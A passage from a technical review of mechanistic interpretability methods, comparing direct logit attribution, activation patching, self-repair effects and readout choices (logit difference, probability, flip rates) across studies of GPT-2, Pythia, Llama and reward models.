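Removing a head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the residual stream makes the stream shorter, so $\sigma'$ is smaller than $\sigma$ and normalization scales up everything that remains. Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio $\sigma/\sigma'$ is 1.02. Rescaling the original logit adds 0.30 and removing the head's rescaled contribution subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's direct effect because it applies to the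 whole logit.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for a substantial share of self-repair, "possibly 30%". That share is the error from freezing the final normalisation, described at the start, and not a response by any later component. It would disappear if researchers compared the ablation with the exact direct effect instead of DLA.

The choice of ablation affects how often the scale changes in this direction. For one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest, the ratio was above 1 for 91% under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head in that layer could raise the correct token's logit even when the head's direct effect was positive.

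The averages also hide a lot of noise. Rushing and Nanda plotted four heads in Pythia-410M over 5,000 individual tokens each. Two heads showed clear self-repair on average, but the amount varied widely between tokens, and sometimes the logit went up after the ablation. Another head had sizeable direct effects that were not clearly related to the effects of ablating it. They concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single clear mechanism or to follow a simple rule, such as every late head recovering 70%.

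### Is it repair?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, disagree with that conclusion. They argue that some components always oppose the ablated one, in proportion to its signal, and that ablation removes this opposition. In their view, later components don't step in when something is missing, and the noise arises because researchers remove a different and unknown amount of signal from each prompt.

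Ahmad and colleagues studied four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-3, Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. Each model had to judge whether a statement was true or false, and each true statement was paired with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted. They examined units smaller than heads and layers, mostly single neurons. In each model, they found a "core" of one or two neurons that account for much of the verdict. Replacing these neurons' activations with those from the paired statement reduced the margin between "true" and "false" tokens by 53–57%.

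Instead of deleting the core, they adjusted its signal in steps. If $a_R$ is a core neuron's activation on the receiver and $a_D$ its activation on the twin, they set it to

$$a(\lambda) = \frac{a_R + a_D}{2} + \lambda\,\frac{a_R - a_D}{2}.$$

The dose $\lambda$ is +1 on an ordinary run. At 0, the neuron's value is halfway between its values on the two statements, so it favours neither. At −1, the neuron has the donor's value, as in ordinary activation patching. The experiments also tested doses as low as −7.

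At each dose, they measured how much a later unit contributed to the verdict. They replaced the unit's activation with its value from the twin prompt, on which the core had received the mirror-image dose, and recorded how far the margin fell. A positive contribution supports the model's original verdict, and a negative one opposes it. Between doses of −1 and +1, the contribution followed a straight line:

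$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

The slope $\gamma$ measures how strongly the unit depends on the core. A unit with a negative slope is a counterweight, and one with a positive slope is a relay. The constant "own" accounts for information that reaches the unit by other routes.

The contribution of a counterweight with a positive constant changes sign at the dose where the two terms cancel, $\lambda = -\text{own}/\gamma$. For example, a unit with a constant ($\text{own}$) of 1 and a slope ($\gamma$) of −3 contributes −2 on an ordinary run, so it opposes the verdict. Its contribution reaches zero at a dose of one third, when the core still favours the right answer. It is +1 when the core is neutral and +4 when the core has the donor's value. A researcher who measured the unit only before and after an ablation would see it change from unhelpful to helpful, and might call it a backup.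 The crossing point depends on the unit, so no single dose marks the change from opposition to support for all units.

Ahmad and colleagues follow one counterweight in each model, adding its contributions on the true and the false statement. All four opposed the verdict on ordinary runs and supported it once the core's signal was weak enough or reversed:

| Model | Contribution on an ordinary run | Contribution at the far end of the reported change |
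|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | −0.10 | +0.25 |
| Gemma-2 | −2.1 | +3.9 |
| Qwen2.5 | −5.7 | +8.7 |
| Mistral | −1.5 | +3.2 |

Of the 81 later units that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at the doses in between with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. Slopes tended to be steeper for units whose input weights more closely matched the core's output weights (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82), so a researcher could partly predict which units will respond before intervening. In GPT-2 Small's circuit for completing a sentence with the right name, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach responded linearly, and all seven were counterweights.

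This is good evidence that some apparent repair comes from removing existing opposition, and it fits the behaviour of the late MLPs in Chinchilla. It doesn't show that all self-repair works this way. The 81 units came from a search for units whose output weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may not hold elsewhere. The main experiment also covers only one task and one position. A straight line between −1 and +1 describes how units respond to the core's normal activations, but an ablation can take the core far outside that range.

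Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one, so the midpoint is 4. Zero ablation on the true statement is then a dose of −4, well past the donor's value. On the false statement, it is a dose of +4, which strengthens the signal for "false" that the researcher meant to remove. Mean ablation is close to neutral on average but not for every pair, and the dose from resample ablation depends on the random replacement.

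Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the responses they checked to the final normalisation, far below Rushing and Nanda's estimate. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because removing a head's output often reduces the norm of the residual stream, while changing a neuron's activation from one normal value to another may not.

### What a donor patch does differently

Resample ablation and activation patching both replace a component's activation with one from another prompt. Resample ablation picks that prompt at random, so the replacement has little to do with the answer. Activation patching usually uses a matched prompt whose activation favors a different answer. Self-repair can affect the two differently, depending on what the later components respond to.

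Suppose a component adds 3 to the margin on the receiver and −3 on the donor. In one model, a counterweight always writes the opposite of two-thirds of that amount. In another, a backup head writes +2 if the component is silent and nothing otherwise. Their combined contributions are:

| Later component | Ordinary run | Component set to zero | Component patched from donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterweight | 3 − 2 = 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 | −3 + 2 = −1 |
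| Backup head | 3 + 0 = 3 | 0 + 2 = 2 | −3 + 0 = −3 |

Zeroing the component lowers the margin by 1 in both models, although its DLA is 3, so the ablation can't distinguish the two mechanisms. Patching the component has a direct effect of 6 in both models, but it lowers the margin by 2 with the counterweight and by 6 with the backup head. The backup head therefore compensates for the component under ablation but not under patching, because the patched component still produces output. The counterweight cancels two-thirds of the direct effect in both cases.

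A real backup head might also respond to the donor's signal, for instance because that signal conflicts with other information in the receiver, so its response to a patch has to be measured. Where the linear relationship holds, a donor patch changes the counterweight's contribution twice as much as neutralising the component does, so patching doesn't avoid the problem.

Recovery can completely hide a counterweight. If nothing else differs between the two runs, the counterweight shrinks the gap between them as much as it shrinks the patch's effect. The margins in the first row are then 2 apart, and the patch moves the margin by 2, so recovery is 100%. Reporting the change in logits next to the component's direct contrast of 6 would reveal the counterweight.

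An ablation can have a small effect even if no other component responds to it. In Khemais's construction with two carriers, for example, the remaining carrier's output stays the same. Recomputing the later components' DLA after the ablation distinguishes this case from self-repair, because in this case none of their scores would change.

Ablating several components in sequence can reveal backups that single ablations miss. Ahmad and colleagues mention concurrent work by Gong and colleagues, who find backup components by removing the primary set and measuring how much larger the effect of further ablations becomes. An increase would be consistent with either row of the table, because a counterweight also becomes more helpful, or less harmful, once the component it opposes is gone.

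### Cancellation and fast estimates of patching

Cancellation causes a separate problem for researchers who estimate patching effects instead of measuring them. Patching every neuron at every position of a long prompt can take billions of runs. Attribution patching instead estimates each effect by multiplying the difference between a component's donor and receiver activations by the gradient of the output, the rate at which the output changes with that activation. Two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for every component.

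AtP* (Kramár et al., 2024) showed that attribution patching, a gradient-based approximation to activation patching, can miss important components when their direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component has a direct effect of +3 and an indirect effect of −2.5, for a total of +0.5. The direct effect is easy to estimate, but the indirect effect passes through later nonlinear layers. If the approximation overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 20%, the estimated total is 3 − 3 = 0, and the component drops out of the ranking.

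They remedy this by blocking the gradient through one later layer at a time, averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates, and rescaling. Blocking the layer responsible for the cancellation exposes the direct effect again. They tested this on individual neurons in Pythia-12B, using a prompt whose answer is Barcelona's country and a donor prompt about Beijing. For the three most serious misses that the remedy corrected, the direct effect was 5.35, 12.2 and 0 times the size of the total effect. Among neurons with any direct effect, the median ratio was 0.77.

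A ratio of 12.2 means that the indirect effect almost entirely cancelled the direct one. The neuron with a ratio of 0 had no direct effect to cancel, so if cancellation explains why the estimate missed it, the cancellation must have been between indirect paths. In all three cases the estimate was wrong, and running the actual patch would have given the correct total effect.

Kramár and colleagues point out that a component can rank low even when its total effect is computed exactly, because later components may compensate for the patch. DLA would then identify a component that patching misses. They also found that cancellation tends to depend on the pair of prompts, so blocking gradients helped less when they averaged over many pairs.

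## Comparisons across all the components of a model

Circuit studies report the components with interesting results, so they don't show how often attribution and patching rank components differently. Measuring that requires scoring every component both ways and comparing the complete lists. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) did this for two models and found no agreement on average. The mean rank correlation was −0.256 for one model and −0.027 for the other.

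### Two reward models

Both are reward models, which score an answer to a prompt with a single number. Developers train them on pairs of answers that people have ranked, then use the scores to train language models. A reward model has the same kind of layers as a language model, but it ends in a single row of weights, $w_r$, instead of one row per token:

$$r = w_r \cdot h_{\text{final}} + b_r.$$

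Here $h_{\text{final}}$ is the residual stream at the last token of the answer and $b_r$ is a constant. Direct logit attribution can still be applied by projecting each component's output onto $w_r$. Flip rates can't cause disagreement because there are no competing tokens and so no argmax prediction. The closest equivalent of the margin is the difference in reward between two answers.

Nadaf studied Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and ArmoRM-Llama-3-8B. Each has 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, which gives 64 components when each attention layer and each MLP counts as one. For patching, the preferred answer was the receiver and the rejected answer was the donor. Nadaf then correlated the size of each component's attribution with the size of its patch effect, ignoring signs:

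| Type of prompt | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

On the Skywork helpfulness example, the last three MLPs had the highest attributions: 5.60 for layer 31, 1.90 for layer 30 and 0.91 for layer 29. The highest patch effects were in the first two layers, with 30.31 for the MLP in layer 0, 11.53 for the MLP in layer 1 and 6.09 for the attention in layer 0, while the late MLPs had almost no patch effect.

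Each of the six correlations comes from a single pair of answers, as Nadaf acknowledges. Three, all negative, have p-values below 0.05, but those p-values are calculated across the 64 components, so they don't measure how much the result would vary between pairs. The attribution half of the finding is better supported, because the last MLP was among the top ten components by attribution in at least 192 of the 200 pairs of each type. Attribution takes about 10 seconds per pair, while patching all 64 components takes about 30 minutes, so patching every pair would have taken far longer.

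### Redundancy and the design of the patch

Nadaf explains the result by redundancy, arguing that other paths can compensate for a late MLP, while nothing later can make up for a damaged early layer. The study doesn't test this, and redundancy can't explain the result for the last MLP, because only the final normalisation comes after it and no other component can respond when its output changes. If the patch had replaced the last MLP's output at the last token with its output at the donor's last token, the reward would have changed by the difference between the MLP's attributions on the two answers, apart from the effect of normalisation.

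The gap between the MLP's attribution of 5.60 and its near-zero patch effect therefore needs another explanation. Nadaf describes the target of attribution as the difference in reward between the answers, which would already remove anything the MLP adds equally to both. Equal contributions could explain the gap only if 5.60 were the MLP's contribution to one answer alone.

The position of the patch is a more likely cause. Attribution uses each component's output at the last token, while the patch replaces that output token by token at the positions both sequences have. If the preferred answer has 120 tokens and the rejected one has 80, the patch stops at token 80 and doesn't replace the output at the longer answer's last token. The last MLP's output at earlier tokens can't affect the reward, so its patch effect is exactly zero whatever its attribution.

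If instead the preferred answer has 80 tokens and the donor has 120, the last token of the preferred answer receives the donor's activation from token 80. Attribution then compares the ends of the two answers, while patching compares the end of the preferred answer with a point partway through the donor. Nadaf doesn't give the answers' lengths, so it isn't clear which case applies to the example. For late layers, the patch matches the attribution only if both answers have the same length.

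In early layers, patching a whole sequence comes close to replacing the preferred answer's text with the rejected answer's text. Both answers follow the same prompt, and a token's activations depend only on the tokens up to that point, so patching the prompt changes nothing. Within the answer, the first MLP's output depends mostly on which token is at each position. Patching it everywhere therefore affects anything in the model that depends on the text, so the large effect doesn't show that layer 0 judges the answer.

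Even so, replacing the whole text would change the reward by only the gap between the two answers' rewards. That gap averaged 6.4 on Skywork's helpfulness pairs, whereas the patch changed the reward by 30.31. This pair may have had an unusually large gap. But disruption could also account for some of the effect, because after the patch the starting vectors and the first attention layer still carry the preferred answer while the first MLP's output comes from the rejected one, a combination no ordinary text would produce. Nadaf's library includes a tool that flags patched activations far outside their normal range, which could help test this.

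The design of the patch doesn't obviously explain every result. On Skywork's correctness example, attention layers 11, 9 and 14 had the largest patch effects (15.75, 13.94 and 13.03). These layers move information between tokens and could influence the reward through later components, much as the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 Small influence the choice of name.

Two smaller differences also affect the comparison. Nadaf's attributions use $w_r$ without the final normalisation, which the patched runs apply. Leaving out its division only rescales all the scores from one run, but leaving out its learned weights can change the order of the components. ArmoRM scores 19 qualities separately and weights them differently for each prompt, but the library uses the plain average of the 19 directions, so the attributions describe an approximation of the reward.

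A fairer comparison would patch only the last token and use many pairs of answers of equal length. The last MLP could then be used to check the set-up, since its patch effect should match its contrast after accounting for the normalisation. If early and middle layers still ranked highest under patching, indirect effects would be a much stronger explanation.

### Layers where readings diverge

If early components cause an effect that shows up in the logits only later, patching should work at earlier layers than those where the output weights show a difference. Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, provide some evidence on this, although they measured whole layers instead of using DLA on components. They reworded 677 school-level maths problems without changing the meaning, for instance by replacing names or writing "60 percent" for "60%". Three language models got the original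 right and the reworded version wrong on 28.8% to 45.1% of problems.

They then applied the logit lens to each layer and recorded the first one at which the original and reworded prompts had different top tokens. For 60 failures per model, they also patched in the residual stream from the original prompt at the tokens that differed, one layer at a time. In a separate test, they set single attention layers and MLPs to zero and checked whether the right answer came back. The layer numbers below are averages:

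| Model | First layer where top tokens differ | Answers restored by patching | First layer where removing attention restores the answer | First layer where removing the MLP restores the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 9.1 | 3 of 60 | 11.8 | 14.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 13.0 | 43 of 60 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2 | 0 of 60 | 5.2 | 3.9 |

In Llama-3 and Qwen2.5, removing a component can restore the answer at a layer well before the one where the top tokens diverge, which is consistent with an early cause that affects the logits late. Mistral shows the opposite order. These layers are averages over different sets of problems, and Han and colleagues don't compare them problem by problem. The top tokens also diverged on problems that the models got right after rewording, on average only about two layers later than on those they got wrong, so divergence doesn't identify the layer that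 caused an error.

The patching results are hard to interpret too. If two prompts have the same number of tokens, patching every differing token in the first layer almost recreates the original prompt, so it should usually restore the answer. Yet patching restored none of 60 answers in Qwen2.5, which is surprising wherever the errors arise. Han and colleagues attribute low recovery to errors spread across many layers. The cause could also be that rewording a number changes how many tokens it takes, so the patch inserts activations at the wrong positions. The same problem can occur when two answers given to a reward model differ in length.

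### Agreement among the components that matter

A correlation over all components can also understate how similar two methods are, because it gives the order of the unimportant components as much weight as the order of the important ones. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, for example, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) scored all 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 200 indirect object identification prompts, using both exact activation patching and a new attribution method.

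The rank correlation between the two methods over all the heads was only 0.39, but the linear correlation was 0.80, and their top-20 lists shared 14 heads. Among the heads with a real patching effect, the rank correlation was 0.905, and the two methods agreed on the sign for every head.

About 900 of the heads had a negligible effect. Suppose two methods rank the other 124 identically, score them as more extreme than the rest, and put the 900 in random order. The expected rank correlation is then

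$$1 - \left(\frac{900}{1024}\right)^3 \approx 0.32.$$

A correlation of 0.39 is therefore compatible with almost complete agreement on the heads that matter. Random order among unimportant components pulls a correlation towards zero, which may partly explain why Nadaf's rank correlation for ArmoRM on correctness was 0.125 when the linear correlation was 0.42. It can't explain Nadaf's clearly negative correlations, because a value of −0.445 requires a trend, such as attributions that rise with depth while patch effects fall.

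The figure of 0.905 also overstates the methods' agreement for another reason, which is that selecting heads by their patching effect leaves out any head with a high attribution score but a small patching effect. The top-20 lists can include such heads, and the methods disagreed on 6 of the 20.

Jantsch and colleagues start from the same vector as DLA, the output weights of the correct token, but pass it backwards through the model. Let $t^{(l+1)}$ be the target vector above layer $l$. The method adds an estimate of how the layer's MLP, and then its attention, would turn a change in the stream into a change in the logit:

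$$t_{\text{mid}} = t^{(l+1)} + g_{\text{MLP}}\big(t^{(l+1)}\big), \qquad t^{(l)} = t_{\text{mid}} + g_{\text{attn}}\big(t_{\text{mid}}\big).$$

A component's score is the dot product of its output and the target vector at its depth. Without the two $g$ terms, the target vector would be the same at every layer, and the score would be DLA, apart from normalisation. These terms estimate the component's indirect effect using linear approximations of the nonlinear steps, so the score estimates a total effect. The method needs one forward and one backward pass. Because it uses no donor prompt, it still measures a level rather than a change between prompts.

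On this task, a score based on a single input can identify most of the same heads as patching if it includes indirect effects. But the main experiments don't include DLA as a baseline, so they don't show how much of the agreement with patching comes from the added terms.

A test of the method's settings gives indirect evidence that those terms matter. Jantsch and colleagues varied how much credit goes to components that supply content and how much goes to those that control later components by changing where attention heads attend or which MLP neurons are active. When they tested the rankings by removing and restoring components on factual prompts, giving about 80% of the weight to control worked best, whereas DLA gives control no weight. They used equal weights elsewhere because that worked better across different tests.

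*Every Component Is a Lookup* traces credit backwards in a related way. It started from the name movers in GPT-2 Small and, without patching, found S-inhibition heads among the sources of their queries in every case.

A score that includes indirect effects can still differ from patching results. Jantsch and colleagues compute their score for the correct token's logit, so it misses heads that help by lowering a competing token's logit. They suggest using a different target to include these heads.

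### From a ranking to a change in the answer

A ranking could agree well with single patches and still be a poor guide to which components work together. The symbolic-regression study by van Breda and Acar is an example. They use "Direct Logit Attribution" to mean replacing one component at a time, for instance with its average activation, and ranking the components by how much the logit changes. In this report, that term means projecting a component's output onto the output weights, and their method counts as patching or ablation scored by a logit.

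Van Breda and Acar built a circuit from this ranking by replacing every component in the encoder, then restoring them in order from the highest-ranked down. For the circuit that produces a sine in the formula, restoring the first 50 components brought no improvement, and the model needed nearly all of the encoder's components to meet the accuracy threshold. But a search over whole sets of components found a circuit of 57. Restoring only those 57 always put the sine among the model's top three predictions, and replacing only them always removed it from the top three.

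The failure is therefore evidence against building circuits from single patches, but it doesn't show that DLA captures only correlations. The ranking measures the effect of removing one component from an otherwise intact model, while the circuit test keeps a few components and removes the rest. A single-patch ranking can be accurate and still fail to identify a working circuit, because removing a component can break a behaviour that restoring it alone doesn't bring back, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's logic-gate example.

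In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) used DLA in the usual sense to select features, then intervened on them. The features are directions learned by sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of many such directions, only a few of them active at once. The models were Gemma 3 1B and 4B, answering multiple-choice questions from eight datasets.

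They began with features that predicted wrong answers and filtered out those that mainly tracked the answer letter, the prompt format or the topic. They then used DLA on the margin between the correct letter and the strongest wrong one to choose 55 features. In each test, they set one feature to zero or to its average, or increased it by one, two or four standard deviations. Adding up every kind of change in the answer gives these totals:

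| Features | Where the intervention took place | Interventions | Answers changed | Average size of margin change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | Final token | 2,500 | 20 | 0.154 |
| Random | Final token | 9,950 | 59 | 0.237 |
| Selected | Question | 21,110 | 41 | 0.158 |
| Random | Question | 15,150 | 20 | 0.135 |
| Selected | Answer options | 20,170 | 61 | 0.216 |
| Random | Answer options | 13,395 | 14 | 0.159 |

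Interventions on the selected features changed 122 of 43,780 answers (0.28%), compared with 0.24% for random features. Nourbakhsh and colleagues count interventions and feature-prompt pairs, so the number of features that ever changed an answer is unknown. At most 55 of the 8,756 pairs changed an answer under any of the five interventions.

The selected features moved the margin further than random features at the question and the answer options, and corrected a larger share of wrong answers there (0.189% against 0.058%). But those positions come before the final token, so DLA there doesn't correspond to a term in the logit. At the final token, where DLA has its usual meaning, the selected features moved the margin less than random ones. The earlier filters also differed between the two groups, so the experiment can't isolate how much DLA helped.

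Nourbakhsh and colleagues also tested features chosen by an adapted version of HalluSAE, which uses DLA with fewer filters to detect false statements. At the final token, these features moved the margin by an average of 1.760, about seven times as far as random features did. They changed only 17 answers in 3,650 interventions, slightly less often than the random features did.

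## The same patch scored by logit difference, probability and flips

Nourbakhsh and colleagues got both HalluSAE results, the large margin changes and the few changed answers, from the same altered runs. The choice of readout alone can therefore change which component looks important. Researchers can measure this effect by scoring the same patched runs in several ways.

### One shift, three scores

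Let the margin $m$ (the logit difference) be the logit of the donor's answer minus the logit of the receiver's. If these are the only two candidates, the probability of the donor's answer is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}.$$

Suppose a patch always adds 2 to the margin. Its other scores depend on where the margin started:

| Margin before | Margin after | Probability before | Probability after | Flip? |
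|---|---|---|---|---|
| −7 | −5 | 0.1% | 0.7% | No |
| −1 | +1 | 27% | 73% | Yes |
| +3 | +5 | 95% | 99% | No |

The last row could arise if the researcher had already patched another component. Heimersheim and Nanda also note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. When readouts disagree, they trust the margin most, because a component can add a fixed amount to a logit (ignoring the final normalisation) but has no comparable way to add a fixed number of percentage points. For example, a head that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1 scores 1 on the margin, whatever the rest of the model does.

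Flips exaggerate small changes near the threshold and miss large changes that don't cross it, as the earlier example with components P and Q showed. They can also attribute to one component an effect that several produce together. Suppose the margin is −7 and patching each of three components adds 3. If a researcher patches them one after another, keeping the earlier patches in place, the margin goes to −4, −1 and then +2. Only the third patch flips the answer, although all three components contribute equally.

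Heimersheim and Nanda plot several metrics for GPT-2 Medium on a prompt about the Eiffel Tower's location. The rank of the correct answer changes sharply near layer 15 and barely changes elsewhere. Near layer 17, a modest rise in logit difference corresponds to a jump in probability, which then levels off.

For one pair of prompts and two candidate answers, logit difference, probability and flips can't rank two patches in opposite orders. Probability always rises with the logit difference, and a flip occurs once the logit difference passes zero. The rankings can differ only when researchers sum or average effects across layers, positions or prompts, or when a token other than the two candidates could be the top prediction.

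The margin can also mislead, because a patch that damages the model can raise it. Suppose the receiver has a margin of −5 and the donor +5, and a patch destroys whatever made the model prefer either answer. The margin moves to 0, so recovery is 50% although the patch transferred nothing about the donor. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this false positive and suggest checking the two logits separately. Probability is less vulnerable, since a damaged model usually spreads its probability over many other tokens. A flip rate that counts only changes to the donor's answer is also less vulnerable.

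### Where GPT-2 XL appears to recall a fact

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares probability with the margin on factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". Meng et al. (2022) had proposed that models recall such facts in their middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject. Zhang and Nanda tested this in GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts. At each token position, they patched MLP outputs from a clean run into a corrupted run, five neighbouring layers at a time.

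They corrupted the prompts either by swapping the subject for another, such as the Colosseum, or by adding random noise to the subject's starting vectors. For each readout, they summed the patch effects over all layers at the last subject token and divided by the sum for the middle subject tokens. A ratio above 1 means that patching had a larger total effect at the last token than at the middle ones.

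| Corrupted prompt | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Subject swapped | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise added to subject | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With swapped subjects, the last token leads by both probability and logit difference, but its lead is much smaller by logit difference. With added noise, the last token leads by probability, but the middle tokens lead by logit difference. Zhang and Nanda found the same tendency with other window sizes and in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

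The curved relationship between margin and probability is enough to produce such a reversal. Suppose the corrupted run has a margin of −7. One patch at the last token adds 5 to the margin, and three separate patches at the middle tokens add 2 each, for a larger total of 6. But the last token's patch raises the probability by 11.8 percentage points, almost 7 times the combined 1.7 points from the other three. Several small contributions add little probability when each starts from a very low baseline.

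The result weakens the evidence that recall is concentrated at one position, because some of the apparent concentration comes from the metric used to score the patch. When the researchers swap subjects, though, the last token still scores slightly higher than other positions on logit difference.

### Which heads each readout finds

Zhang and Nanda also patched single attention heads, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. In one task, GPT-2 Small completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year. In another, a four-layer model fills in the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. The third is the name task from *Interpretability in the Wild*, with the two names in the first clause replaced by random ones. The table lists the heads detected when Zhang and Nanda swapped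 tokens. For the Python task, it includes only heads acting at the final position.

| Task | Detected by logit difference | Detected by probability |
|---|---|---|
| Later year | 6.9, 7.10, 8.11, 9.1, 10.4 | 7.10, 8.11, 9.1 |
| Python documentation | 2.3, 3.0, 3.5, 3.6 | 3.0, 3.6 |
| Indirect object | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0, 10.7, 11.10 | 9.9 |

Each list of heads detected using probability is a subset of the corresponding list for the margin. This may be partly due to the cutoff, which rises with the standard deviation. If probability magnifies the effects of one or two heads, the standard deviation rises, and the other heads need larger effects to count as detected. A head missing from the list can still have a real effect.

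With added noise, the scores can even disagree about whether a head helps or harms. In the later-year task, head 6.1 was harmful by logit difference and helpful by probability. The probability score is the total probability of all valid years, while the logit difference is the sum of the logits of valid years minus the sum for earlier years. So a head that raised the logits of all years, but those of earlier years slightly more, could improve the probability score and worsen the logit difference. Zhang and Nanda found the noise results for this task very erratic, so one head's change of sign is weak evidence.

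### Why probability can hide harmful components

In the indirect-object row, probability fails more systematically. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 are the negative name movers, which lower the logit of the correct name. The margin detects both heads, but probability misses them because it can't fall below zero.

In one version of the task, Zhang and Nanda replaced only the second mention of the repeated name. The right name had a probability of 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. The average effect across heads was 0.003 and the standard deviation was 0.015, which put the cutoff for a harmful head at −0.027. Head 11.10 had an effect of −0.022, which did not reach the cutoff. To be detected, it would have had to lower the probability from 0.03 to 0.003 or less.

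When they added noise to that name instead, the starting probability was 0.13, and both negative heads passed the cutoff. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the right name's starting probability was 0.0005, and probability detected neither head, while the margin could still detect them. They therefore recommend avoiding probability as a readout.

A flip rate has the same problem in this direction of patching. The corrupted run already gives the wrong answer, so a patch that pushes it further from the right one can't cause a flip. Patching from the corrupted run into the clean one could move the right name's probability either way, because it starts at about 0.48 in the clean run. Zhang and Nanda tested only patches into the corrupted run, and they didn't compare logit difference or probability with flips.

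### Logit difference and interchange accuracy side by side

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives a continuous and a discrete score for each of 11 patches. It uses the same name task in GPT-2 Small, with pairs of prompts that differ only in the order of the first two names: "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and the same text beginning "Then, John and Mary". The right answer is "Mary" in both. The S-inhibition heads send the name movers a signal about which position to avoid, so transferring only that signal between prompts should make the model answer "John".

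Recovery doesn't work here, since the two unpatched runs have nearly the same margin and the formula would divide by a number close to zero. Makelov and colleagues instead measured the fractional decrease in the margin of the right name over the wrong one:

$$\text{decrease} = 1 - \frac{m_{\text{patched}}}{m_R}.$$

A decrease of 0% means no change, 100% means no preference between the names, and more than 100% means a preference for the wrong name. The discrete score, interchange accuracy, is the share of patches after which the model predicts the wrong name.

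Most of the patches replace an activation along only one direction. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, and $c_R$ and $c_D$ are the receiver's and donor's activations, the patched activation is

$$c_R + \big(v \cdot c_D - v \cdot c_R\big)\,v.$$

Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction so that patching it changes the output as desired. Makelov and colleagues used it to find one direction in the layer 8 MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They computed a third direction from the gradient of the name movers' attention. They also split each direction into a row-space part, which a later weight matrix passes on, and a null-space part, which that matrix maps to zero.

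| What the patch replaces | Decrease in margin | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Learned residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its row-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Full residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Gradient direction | 111.5% | 45.1% |
| Its row-space part | 106.5% | 40.6% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Null-space part of the residual direction | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| Row-space part of the MLP direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
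| Null-space part of the gradient direction | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| Null-space part of the MLP direction | 0% | 0.0% |
| Full MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |

The patches rank in the same order under both readouts, except that the last three tie on interchange accuracy. The gaps between patches differ much more across the readouts. Patching the learned MLP direction removes nearly half the margin but changes only 4.2% of predictions, which could easily be mistaken for no effect.

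For the gradient direction, the average decrease is above 100%, yet fewer than half of the predictions change. A decrease above 100% doesn't guarantee that most predictions flipped, because a minority of large reversals could raise the average that high.

Makelov and colleagues prefer the margin because circuits often have several components that send the same signal. A component that consistently removes half the margin may never change an answer alone, but three such components together would if their effects roughly add.

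Their own results show that a large margin change can also mislead. Patching the whole MLP activation had almost no effect in the desired direction, so Makelov and colleagues consider the 46.7% an illusion. They explain it with a small network that turns an input $x$ into the hidden activations $(x, 0, x)$ and multiplies these by the output weights $(0, 2, 1)$ to give $x$. The output ignores the first activation, and the second never varies. But patching from an input $x'$ along the direction that mixes these two equally gives

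$$\left(\frac{x+x'}{2},\ \frac{x'-x}{2},\ x\right),$$

for which the output is $(x'-x)+x = x'$. The patch transfers the donor's answer through a unit that the network doesn't normally use. In GPT-2 Small, removing the part of the MLP direction that the output weights ignore cut its effect from 46.7% to 13.5%, which fits this explanation.

A researcher using interchange accuracy would have discarded that direction, but only because its effect was too small to change the model's answers. The metric does not reliably rule out illusory directions, since one with a larger effect would change answers.

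### When the chosen token is the behaviour

Flips also measure behaviour directly under greedy decoding, where the model always outputs its top token. A patch that lowers the top token's margin from 7 to 5 doesn't change the output. Finding which components make a model give a wrong answer therefore requires a score that shows whether the answer changed. If the model samples its output instead, probability matters directly because it determines how often each answer appears.

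In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a misleading cue, such as "I think the answer is B", and counted a flip when a model switched from the right answer to the cued one. They took the model's answer from the logits of the option letters. This matched the greedy-decoded answer on 94–100% of prompts in the five instruction-tuned models and the training checkpoints they checked, so the flips correspond closely to what a user would see. The match was less close for base models given plain text.

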